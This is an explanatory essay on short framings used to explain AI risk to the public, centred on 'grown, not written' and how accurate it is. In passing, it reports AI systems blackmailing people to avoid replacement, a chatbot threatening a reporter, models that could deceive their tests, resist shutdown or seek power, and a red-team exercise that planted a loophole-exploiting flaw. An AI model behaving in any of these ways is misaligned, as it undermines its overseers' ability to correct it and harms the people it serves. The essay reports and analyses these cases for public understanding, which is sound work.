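# Short framings for explaining AI risk to the public

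## Why compress the case for AI risk into a sentence?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They often explain why with a framing, a short description that emphasizes one aspect of a subject. One example is "Neural networks are grown, not written." Other framings compare humans living beside smarter machines with apes living beside humans, cite scientists who have warned of extinction, or retell an incident in which an AI system did something its makers never asked for.

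The listener usually believes, sensibly, that engineers write a program's behaviour as code and fix misbehaviour by finding the faulty line. Many people think chatbots work this way too. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and Mishra (2026) reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?*. Of the respondents, 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and another 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% chose the accurate option, that the system had read huge amounts of text. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, though some may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web. Still, only 28% said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better (27%).

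A full explanation of AI risk takes time. It has to correct the belief that AI is ordinary code, whose bugs people wrote and can remove, before it can explain why anyone worries about losing control of AI. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, runs to several thousand words. Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch, offers "the simplest argument I know of" in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026), and it still takes more than two thousand. In a note about the essay, Linch (2026) complained that earlier introductions overload newcomers with extra detail, elaborate analogies, jargon and replies to objections that only insiders would raise, then admitted that the essay fixed only some of these problems.

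### The terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs score better on a chosen measure.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly describes a misaligned system as one whose goals do not match what its designers want. Some philosophers instead call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from the point of view of humanity at large. These definitions conflict when the makers are malicious. A system that perfectly obeys a maker who wants a biological weapon is aligned under the first definition but still dangerous.

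Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word in 2014, and *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* stresses that his definition includes writing novels and persuading people as well as calculus and chess. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* sets a more practical test. The AI must be able to substantially surpass humanity in strategically important activities, such as science, economics and war, but it need not write good novels.

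The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, following Toby Ord, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the standard example, but a world in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future would count too.

### The full argument

With those words in place, the case for catastrophe goes as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, and they may succeed.
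2. The behaviour of such a system comes from training, not from a specification that engineers write.
3. Its goals may therefore differ from the goals its makers intended.
4. A more capable system with different goals could resist correction.
5. No reliable remedy exists, and competition discourages anyone from waiting for one.

The conclusion is that building such systems under present conditions carries a serious risk of catastrophe, up to and including extinction.

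This list is a reconstruction, and no single author makes the case in exactly these words. MIRI makes five points: AI will not stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely be goal-oriented, it will very likely have the wrong goals, wrong goals would be lethal, and an aggressive enough policy response can avert the catastrophe. Linch makes four: companies are building superhuman AI, much of it will seek goals in the real world, its makers can only grow and shape it, and this can end very badly.

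MIRI and Linch both treat goal-seeking as a separate claim, whereas it is only implicit in step 3 of the five steps. That leaves a gap, because a listener who pictures future AI as a superb encyclopedia, which has no goals, has no reason to go from "its behaviour comes from training" to "its goals may differ". MIRI fills the gap by defining goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome, with no feelings required. Linch fills it by pointing to incentives, since an AI that runs a factory is worth more money than one that gives brilliant advice on running it.

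The reconstruction is also milder than MIRI's version. It uses "may" and "could" where MIRI writes "very likely", and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. But it emphasizes competition more than either text does. Linch mentions competitive pressure once, near the end, and MIRI notes that a cautious project can halt voluntarily without stopping the incautious ones.

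A third version, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes steps that the list omits. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates it as six premises about the world by 2070. Two of them come after the claim that misaligned systems will seek power: that the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad cites philosophers who give reasons to deny even the last premise, which sounds obvious. One reason is that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous.

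The five steps also leave out some of the AI catastrophes that people fear, because they describe only loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), written after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned of extinction, gives two broad paths, in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

### Who disputes which step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject step 1. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of self-play works because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving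 cars improved through a similar loop of practice and data, but this took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous. They add that their argument would hold even if the laboratories' methods improved arbitrarily fast, since in their view both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Step 1 as worded is about what companies can build, so it could still be true if deployment is slow. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, one system will not suddenly outmatch everybody.

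Step 2 is the least controversial of the five. Even sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor say that machine learning spares programmers from devising logic for each new task, though they note that a good deal of hand-written code remains around the trained part. A social media recommender can have about a million lines of it. Sceptics and alarmed researchers largely agree on this step, but 61% of the American public got it wrong, which partly explains why communicators like to begin there.

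Thorstad disputes the move from steps 2 and 3 to disaster. He grants that some misalignment is nearly certain, but argues that it may be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, and he finds no good argument that training will produce one. In the classic illustration, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run its trials faster. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, an older chatbot, and it declined on ordinary moral grounds. MIRI's answer to this sort of evidence is that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. Both observations can be true. The disagreement is about whether good answers today are evidence of how a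 system will behave later, when it is more capable and the situation is new.

Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal, it will usually get further if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains resources, so systems with very different goals might all resist shutdown and seek power. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this settles what an agent will do. He remarks that money would serve many of his own aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the qualified claim that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek power. It also concedes that nobody has yet given the general claim a satisfactory formal statement or proof. The claim that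 a system "could resist correction" is modest enough to withstand most of these objections, but the conclusion about catastrophe is not, because it requires resistance that succeeds on a very large scale.

Alignment researchers disagree about step 5. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, took an optimistic view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), despite its title. His team has one AI try to lure another into misbehaving while a third judges the transcript, and scores improved markedly over six months of 2025. He reported that after some fairly simple additions to the training data, "agentic misalignment" (the best-known case is blackmailing people to avoid being replaced) fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from September 2025 on. This also counts against the gloomier readings of step 3. But Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode",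 because they can read and understand what present models produce, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. He plans to build an AI about as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people still can, and have it work on aligning superintelligence.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) collects the range of opinion. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he expects current methods to be enough. In his view, progress has been smooth, so developers can fail many times and learn. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, cut his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, thinks that much of today's toolkit starts to fail once models are far more capable than people. Russell believes safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation.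 An Anthropic researcher's memo, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Most of these people agree about the present but differ on whether trial and error will keep working once humans can no longer check the results. MIRI's pessimism comes largely from its view that people could not recover from failing the first real test.

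### What a first explanation can omit

Experts constantly discuss scaling laws, which the five steps leave out. These laws describe a pattern researchers observe in training: as a network gets more weights, data and computation, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve. The curve helps companies decide how large a system to build, but it does not predict which new abilities will come with the lower error.

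Takeoff theory is about how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems, and this loop takes AI far beyond human ability in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good called the loop an intelligence explosion. In a slow takeoff, the same progress takes years or decades.

A newcomer doesn't need to know about scaling laws or takeoff speed. Scaling laws are evidence for step 1, but a person can understand that companies may succeed without seeing the curve. A fast takeoff is a further claim, and every claim presented as necessary gives the listener another chance to reject the argument. Someone who believes the danger depends on a fast takeoff, and gives that a 50% chance, will halve their estimate of the risk before hearing the rest. Linch is openly unsure whether superhuman AI is three years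 away or thirty, and maintains that the basic case holds either way. Speed does matter to step 5, however, because Garriga-Alonso's kind of optimism depends on having time to learn from failures.

### Framing, analogy and argument

The five steps form an argument because each is a claim that somebody can deny, and denying one weakens the conclusion. A framing does not need that structure. "Grown, not written" is an explanatory framing, meaning that it conveys one fact or mechanism of AI, in this case roughly step 2. It does not by itself imply extinction, since people grow many harmless things.

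An analogy encourages listeners to apply a conclusion from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. MIRI compares training an AI to training a tiger, since teaching a tiger not to eat you does not make it share your wish to stay alive. The comparison is memorable, but it takes a dangerous drive for granted, because tigers already have an appetite for meat. Step 3 is supposed to establish whether a trained network ends up with anything comparable. An analogy can make that step easier to follow, but the step still needs its own evidence. MIRI itself lists overreliance on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI, though the same document uses a chess program, crabgrass on a building site and horses that were turned into glue. Sceptics use analogies too, as Thorstad does with his bank.

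### Understanding, concern and action

A communicator may want a listener to understand the argument, worry about the risk, or act. Researchers have to measure these results separately.

Testing understanding requires questions with right answers. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts neural network inspection tools for non-experts, includes a good example. A chatbot that cannot search the web answers a question correctly, and respondents choose an explanation of how it produced the answer. The right option is that it generated the answer from patterns in its training and looked nothing up. Someone can get this right and still feel calm about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, know how training works and reject the alarm.

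Concern is an attitude: how worried people are, how likely they think a disaster is, or how important they consider AI relative to other problems (its salience). A person can be concerned in one of these ways and not another, and may think extinction is possible but still consider paying the rent more important. People can also be concerned about AI without understanding it. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 19% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy and 17% on mental health, and demand for regulation crossed party lines. Mishra's data cover different respondents, so we can't tell whether the same individuals are both concerned and misinformed, but pessimism and support for regulation are evidently common in a country where most people misidentify how a chatbot learned to write.

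Action means signing a petition, donating, calling a legislator, or changing a vote. Telling a pollster that government should regulate AI falls between concern and action, because it takes little effort.

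## What does "grown, not written" mean, and how accurate is it?

"Grown, not written" is a short way of stating step 2 of the full argument, that an AI system's behaviour comes from training. People use at least half a dozen versions of the phrase, some easier to defend than others.

### Where the phrase comes from

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". He credited the line to his co-founder Chris Olah, who helped start mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internals to work out how it produces its answers.

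Olah made the same point years earlier. In 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he observed that networks could classify images and translate text although nobody knew how to write a program that did these things directly. If an alien organism with such abilities landed on Earth, he said, biologists would fight for the right to study it. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares a trained network to compiled software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool converts it into a binary, which a machine can run but people can barely follow. Training turns a goal directly into something like the binary, without any source code. Interpretability researchers are trying to reconstruct the missing source code.

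By June 2024, a commenter on the forum post *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* was recommending the phrase "we GROW AI", based on talks to audiences ranging from students to politicians. The commenter found it more intuitive than the technical term "black box" and thought the loss of accuracy was small. By October 2024, a preview copy of *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, a page from the campaign group PauseAI, which wants to pause AI development, used "grown, not programmed". The wording closest to "grown, not written" comes from Olah in late 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, which includes a separate interview with Olah, he explains a network's abilities with "we grew it. We didn't write it." It is unclear who said it first. Amodei describes Olah as "fond of saying" it, so Olah may have used the line in conversation long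 before anyone recorded it.

The garden imagery spread in 2025. Amodei compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) likened the work to gardening and quoted Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher whom Amodei thanks for comments on his essay. Wattenberg said you can plant, water and weed a tomato without any idea how the plant works. That September, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is titled *Grown, Not Crafted*.

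The accuracy of the phrase depends on the verb. "Not written" and "not programmed" mean only that no person composed the behaviour as code, which is true. "Not built" is harder to defend. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares begins his explanation of "grown rather than built" with people assembling huge numbers of computers and huge amounts of data, which sounds a lot like building. Amodei avoids this objection by saying "more than" instead of "rather than".

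"Not made" is even worse. Sean Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that chatbots are plainly human artefacts, the product of research, engineering and product design. "Not crafted" is true if it means that nobody shaped each weight for a purpose, but a listener could take it to mean that the makers were careless. The essay *Keep the Future Human* describes the weights as crafted "(or perhaps 'grown' or 'found')". "Found" is a good word because training is a kind of search, though nobody seems to have used it in a slogan. Another commenter on the forum post proposed "AIs are trained, not designed", which names the real process, but a newcomer doesn't know what training is.

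As Trott noticed, plants grow, but farmers also grow plants, so "grown" usefully allows for human effort without implying complete control. But Olah goes on to call the result an "almost biological entity," and some listeners will conclude that AI is alive.

### Training, with one weight

A network with a single weight is enough to show what training does. It makes its prediction by multiplying its input x by its weight w. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3.

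1. The network predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The error is the square of the gap between prediction and target, so it is (1 − 3)² = 4.
3. The training program calculates how fast the error changes as w changes. This rate is the gradient, and here it equals 2 × (prediction − target) × x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the error.
4. The program moves w in the direction that lowers the error, by a step of 0.1 times the gradient. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
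5. The network now predicts 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, and the error has fallen to (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16.

A second round takes w to 1.46 and the error to 0.0064. Further rounds bring w closer to 1.5, which gives exactly 3. This procedure is called gradient descent.

Nobody typed in 1.5, but people chose the example, the rule that the network multiplies, the squared error as the score, and the size of the step. These choices affect the result. With a step of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first round overshoots to w = 2.9, the prediction becomes 5.8, and the error rises from 4 to 7.84. The error then grows with every later round.

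Anyone can read this network, because a weight of 1.5 means "multiply by one and a half". A network with two weights is harder to read. Suppose it takes two inputs, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results, and that both inputs equal 2 in every training example, with a target of 3 as before. Any two weights that sum to 1.5 give a perfect score. Training changes both weights by the same amount in every round, so with small enough steps, weights that start at 0.5 and 0 end at 1 and 0.5, while weights that start at 0 and 0.5 end at 0.5 and 1.

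Both of these networks make no errors on the training data. But on the inputs 2 and 0, a combination that never came up in training, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 1. The starting weights determined which answer each network gives, not a choice by the designers. In real networks, the starting weights are random.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next fragment of a text. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes its training as the same loop, repeated billions of times with billions of weights. Training adjusts each weight according to whether it made the right continuation more or less likely. Later stages use other scores. Soares tells Mounk that companies also train models to produce answers that people give a thumbs up, and to write out chains of reasoning that lead to correct solutions.

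Olah's version of the metaphor fits this procedure quite closely. In it, the architecture (the fixed plan of how the network's parts connect) is a scaffold, and the score is a light. People set up both, and the network grows along the scaffold towards the light.

In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers can change a behavior by editing the code that produces it. A shop's website might contain a line such as "if order_total > 50, delivery_fee = 0". If free delivery should begin at 40, a programmer finds the line and changes the number, and can tell in advance what will happen. Soares uses the millennium bug as his example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so their programs would treat 2000 as 1900. They had in effect instructed the computers to fail, and it took a great deal of work to correct those instructions. No such line of code made Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threaten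 a reporter, so programmers couldn't stop the behavior by editing one.

Someone who says "grown, not written" usually means that nobody specified the behaviour, nobody can fully read the mechanism, and nobody can repair a fault by editing a line. These three claims need separate tests, because one can be true without the others. In the one-weight network, for example, training set the weight, but anybody can read it and correct it by hand.

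### Did nobody specify the behaviour?

People specify a lot about how a model is made. Amodei lists the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and compares them with choosing a species of plant and giving it water, sunlight and a trellis. Trott adds that researchers know exactly what task they set the model in its main training, predicting upcoming words, and roughly how the later stages teach it to follow instructions.

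These choices give developers real control. One critic in the comments on *Most People Don't Realize* compared a model with rocket exhaust. Engineers can't steer the exhaust after ignition, but they can design the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. Similarly, developers can change a model quite predictably during training. The critic made a testable prediction that every language model that is good at chess will turn out to have a lot of chess in its training data.

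Refusals are even more deliberate, because chatbots' makers train them to turn down certain requests. Another commenter thought that people who complain about programmers putting this behaviour in are "more right than not". So telling the public that nobody decided how a chatbot behaves is false for refusals.

But choosing a training target doesn't specify everything the model learns. Trott gives examples of abilities that nobody set as a target. A model trained to predict words becomes sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, and what a character in a story knows. He grants that researchers still argue about whether this amounts to real knowledge of grammar or of minds. Either way, it is a by-product of training, and researchers have no theory for predicting which by-products will appear.

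He illustrates this with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its makers adjust it until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it has also learned to drive forwards and backwards in ways that suit the situation. They have hypotheses about why this happened but do not know which cogs are responsible.

So the claim should be narrower. Developers specify the goals for training and some of the ways the finished model behaves, but they don't specify how the model meets those goals or choose everything else it learns along the way. The two-weight network had the same problem on a tiny scale, because its designers got exactly the behaviour they had asked for on the examples they had thought of, but not necessarily on others.

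The plant comparison makes AI development sound more predictable than it is. A tomato seed contains inherited instructions that reliably produce a tomato plant, and gardeners know what to expect because they have seen the result many times. A network starts from random numbers. Soares says that people can't predict how capable a new model will be and have to run it to find out.

### Can anyone read the mechanism?

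People have disputed this claim more than the others, including in statements to governments. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models whose logic nobody can see. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects the responses. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it.

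The writer Arlie Coles makes a more respectable form of Andreessen Horowitz's mistaken objection. Quoted in Mind Matters (2023), Coles insists that "we do know what we're building and how it works", and that specialists should explain it to the public instead of mystifying it. Trott has met this view in his own field, where a reviewer criticised one of his papers on the ground that researchers already know, more or less, how language models work, though the other reviewers disagreed.

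Part of this dispute is about what "the AI" refers to. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI engineers write readable code, but that this code is what adjusts the weights. The AI is the adjusted weights. An engineer who hears "nobody understands AI" may take it as a claim about the code, which engineers do understand, and reasonably object.

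The rest of the dispute is about levels of explanation. Anyone with access to a model can list its weights and repeat the arithmetic that leads to an answer, but they generally can't say what the arithmetic means. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with explaining a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, by starting with quantum fields. The explanation could be entirely true and still teach the listener nothing about the gears. Their standard for real understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted the effect of changing one.

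No one understands a modern language model like that, but the claim that "we have no idea how it works" has also been false for some time.

Researchers made their early progress on networks that recognise images. These contain neurons, small units that each compute one number from the numbers fed to them, and some turned out to have clear functions. Olah's group found one that responds to cars. It takes strong input from a window detector above and a wheel detector below, which together give a rough but readable description of a car. The group also studied a family of neurons that detect curves, and understood them well enough to rewrite that part of the network by hand. A vague or mistaken explanation would have produced a version that didn't work. But in 2021 the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds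 of billions.

Language models brought a second problem, superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts. This works because most concepts are absent at any given moment. Japan and Italy rarely come up in the same sentence, so they can share some neurons without much interference. As a result, a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things and has no meaning on its own.

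Sparse autoencoders, a technique borrowed from signal processing, partly got around this by finding combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for musical genres that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the 30 million are at most 3% of the total.

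Researchers then began to trace how concepts lead to one another. Amodei's example is a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". In that case, people can see the steps the model took to reach its answer. By spring 2025, Anthropic had traced only a small number of such circuits, and Amodei expects there are millions.

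Assessments of this progress vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares, who admire the field and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, guess that it is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be. They also say that researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though they acknowledge that this figure is not a calculation. In April 2025, Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also worried that AI would advance too fast for this to help, and thought systems equal to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

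In July 2025 Nanda, who had corrected Andreessen Horowitz, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely. The episode's summary suggests the more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and combining that with other methods. The software engineer Sean Goedecke became more optimistic. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, he starts from the idea that models are grown and opaque, and finds that researchers can say a surprising amount about how they think.

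Some critics doubt that researchers should look for a part-by-part explanation of AI models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that these models are complex systems with vast numbers of weakly connected components, and that the complexity that makes them opaque also makes them powerful. Few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues the opposite. Researchers have complete access to a model's weights and internal activity, so they have everything they need if they can learn how to interpret it. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to be hopeful, but it is right about the access. No botanist or neuroscientist can record every part of a living thing at every moment. Yudkowsky and Soares can still plausibly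 claim that neuroscientists understand AI researchers' brains better than AI researchers understand their models, which is rather discouraging given how much more access AI researchers have.

The claim "nobody can fully read the mechanism" is still accurate despite all this, but only because it includes the word "fully". Communicators who drop that word, or who say "black box" as though nobody had ever seen inside, are describing the field as it was before Olah's group began its work.

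### Repairs without a line to edit

The claim about repairs sounds like it follows from the claim about reading, but there is separate evidence about it. Researchers have fixed a fault in a model by directly changing its internals.

In 2024 people noticed that chatbots would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had built a tool that records which parts of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, are active during an answer and describes in English what usually activates them. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

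Yudkowsky was in the audience and applauded. He had never before seen anyone find a faulty influence inside a language model and remove it. But he notes that the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix, whereas this took months of research and great ingenuity. Suppressing every part of the model that has to do with dates is also less precise than changing 50 to 40 in the shop's code, since the model presumably needs those parts when somebody asks about a date.

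Anthropic has shown the same kind of control. Its researchers found the combination of neurons that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models. When they turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge constantly, even in unrelated conversations. This shows that the combination affects the model's behaviour, but also that the researchers' control was imprecise.

Developers normally repair a model by retraining it with different data because, as Goodfire explains, a faulty model produces no error message that points to a specific problem. The commenter who proposed "trained, not designed" compared retraining to hitting a dog with a rolled-up newspaper and hoping that it works out what it did wrong. The same person conceded that this isn't quite fair to methods in which a second AI does the correcting from written instructions.

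Retraining often fixes unwanted behaviour. Leike reports, for example, that additions to the training data nearly eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's models. Developers can also put filters around a model. These are ordinary code that anyone can edit, although Amodei says that users have a huge number of ways to get past them. It is therefore wrong to tell people that AI companies can't fix their products, and listeners who have watched chatbots improve will know it.

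A programmer who fixes a fault by editing a line of code can usually explain why the fix worked, but a developer who retrains a model changes a great many weights at once and has to find out by testing whether the fault is gone or has only stopped appearing in the tests. More testing is a reasonable answer for most faults. Amodei thinks it is a poor answer for deception, because a deceptive system would be trying to pass the tests. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

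One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that inspection can help with this. A "red team" secretly trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But people had planted the flaw, and the blue teams knew there was something to find.

### Why "grown" does not mean "dangerous"

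Suppose that all three claims, suitably trimmed, are true. Nothing alarming follows yet.

A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize* made this objection by sorting engineered things into two groups. Experts can readily explain why aeroplanes, bridges and the Linux operating system behave as they do. They often can't do so for plant varieties, most pharmaceutical drugs and trained AI models, yet people eat the plants and take the drugs anyway. The commenter thought that saying nobody has any idea how crops or medicines work would be roughly true but rather misleading, and that the same goes for AI.

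Crops and drugs are technologies, so they are also evidence against Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His footnote lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, though most of those aren't technologies.

The critic who used the rocket example also listed the weather, the immune system and other people's brains. Nobody can reduce these to a simple diagram of causes, but people still say they understand the weather, and they still board aeroplanes.

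People who think AI is dangerous have several replies. One is that AI developers have no record comparable to farmers' thousands of years of breeding plants, least of all for systems more capable than any that exist. The farming record rules out many possible disasters, even though it doesn't explain how plants work. Another reply is that drugs and crops can do only limited damage. A drug harms only those who take it, and a new variety of wheat resists control only in the ways plants usually do. Human brains are opaque too, but human preferences are mostly not too strange, and no human has superhuman abilities to pursue them with.

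The experience argument applies to any unfamiliar technology, and it weakens as AI companies gain experience, at least with the kinds of systems they already have. The argument about limits is better, but it depends entirely on what future AI will be able to do and what it will try to do. Those are steps 1, 3 and 4 of the full argument, and describing AI as "grown" doesn't support any of them.

The forum post's author accepted much of this, but replied that learning that AI belongs with drugs and crops should make people somewhat less confident that it is safe, without leading them to treat it as exactly as safe as those. The author also suspected that many people are comfortable with AI because they assume somebody understands it, and would change their minds if they learned otherwise. The post includes no data on this. Several commenters thought it overestimates what the public knows, since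 many people have no clear idea of what software is and so have never pictured it as "written".

A short comment in the same discussion shows that understanding and safety are only weakly linked. Computer viruses are in the same category as bridges and aeroplanes, because people wrote them and can read them. Biological weapons are in the same category as crops, because both are grown. Each category includes both safe and dangerous things, so whether people know how something works doesn't determine whether it is safe.

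In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add to the metaphor the claim that training strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily improves the score, which need not be the one the designers had in mind. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter them. Other framings address whether this leads to dangerous goals in more capable systems. That it does is a further claim with its own evidence, and a listener can accept "grown" without accepting it.

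Amodei draws the more limited conclusion that because people can't see inside the models, they can't rule out that a model will deceive them or seek power. For the same reason, they can't catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, so in early 2025 he saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. He says he can sympathise both with people who find the theoretical arguments for these dangers compelling and with people who find them laughable. On this view, the models' opacity leaves open whether they are dangerous.

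He and MIRI agree almost word for word that AI is grown, but he runs a company that builds it and wants more money for interpretability, while MIRI wants a worldwide halt. Both understand the metaphor, so "grown" does not imply "dangerous". They disagree about how bad the likely outcomes are and whether researchers can learn to read the models in time.

Trott has used the metaphor himself but has mixed feelings about it, because it leaves unclear what nobody understands. He now prefers to say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. This is much longer than "grown, not written" but also much more accurate. A listener couldn't infer a catastrophe from either one.

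## What do the other common framings explain, and where does each break down?

"Grown, not written" covers only the first two steps of the full argument. For steps 3 and 4, communicators use stories about wishes, evolution and tiger cubs to show that an AI's goals may differ from the ones its makers intended, and stories about apes, chess masters and fast-thinking aliens to show that people could lose to a more capable system. Listeners need both kinds, because the stories about capability don't explain why an AI would want to harm anyone, and the stories about goals don't explain why nobody would switch it off.

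### Midas, genies and paperclips

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then his food turns to gold too. Stuart Russell has long used the story to explain misalignment, and other people use a genie who grants wishes literally. The wish stands for the objective people give an AI, and the ruined food stands for the things they cared about but didn't think to mention.

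Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) give a more everyday example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. A friend you ask for coffee will pour a cup from the pot or buy one. The friend won't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although you never ruled these out. Schneier and Raghavan complain that the major benchmarks measure what an AI can do but not whether it does what you meant. Their proposed coefficient would measure the gap between what you meant and what the AI does.

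Chatbots have made the genie framing less convincing, because they are quite good at guessing what people mean. GPT-4o didn't take the request literally when Thorstad gave it Russell's cancer scenario. The best reply is that the framing describes training, which improves whatever score people chose, rather than the finished chatbot. A chatbot could understand that its makers wanted honesty and still have learned to flatter.

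The Midas story doesn't help explain step 4, because nothing in it resists correction. In Ovid's version, Midas repents, and the god who granted his wish lets him wash it away in a river.

Yudkowsky now describes a problem that the Midas story doesn't fit, since Midas got the wish he chose. *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Rob Bensinger's defense of his MIRI colleagues' book, quotes a recent comment of Yudkowsky's. The old worry was that people would give an AI nearly all of their values but leave one out, so that it cared about love and happiness but not music. Yudkowsky thinks present methods are too crude to get that close. He expects training to get some values roughly right on the examples it covers, but the outcome the AI most prefers to be entirely different from what people want.

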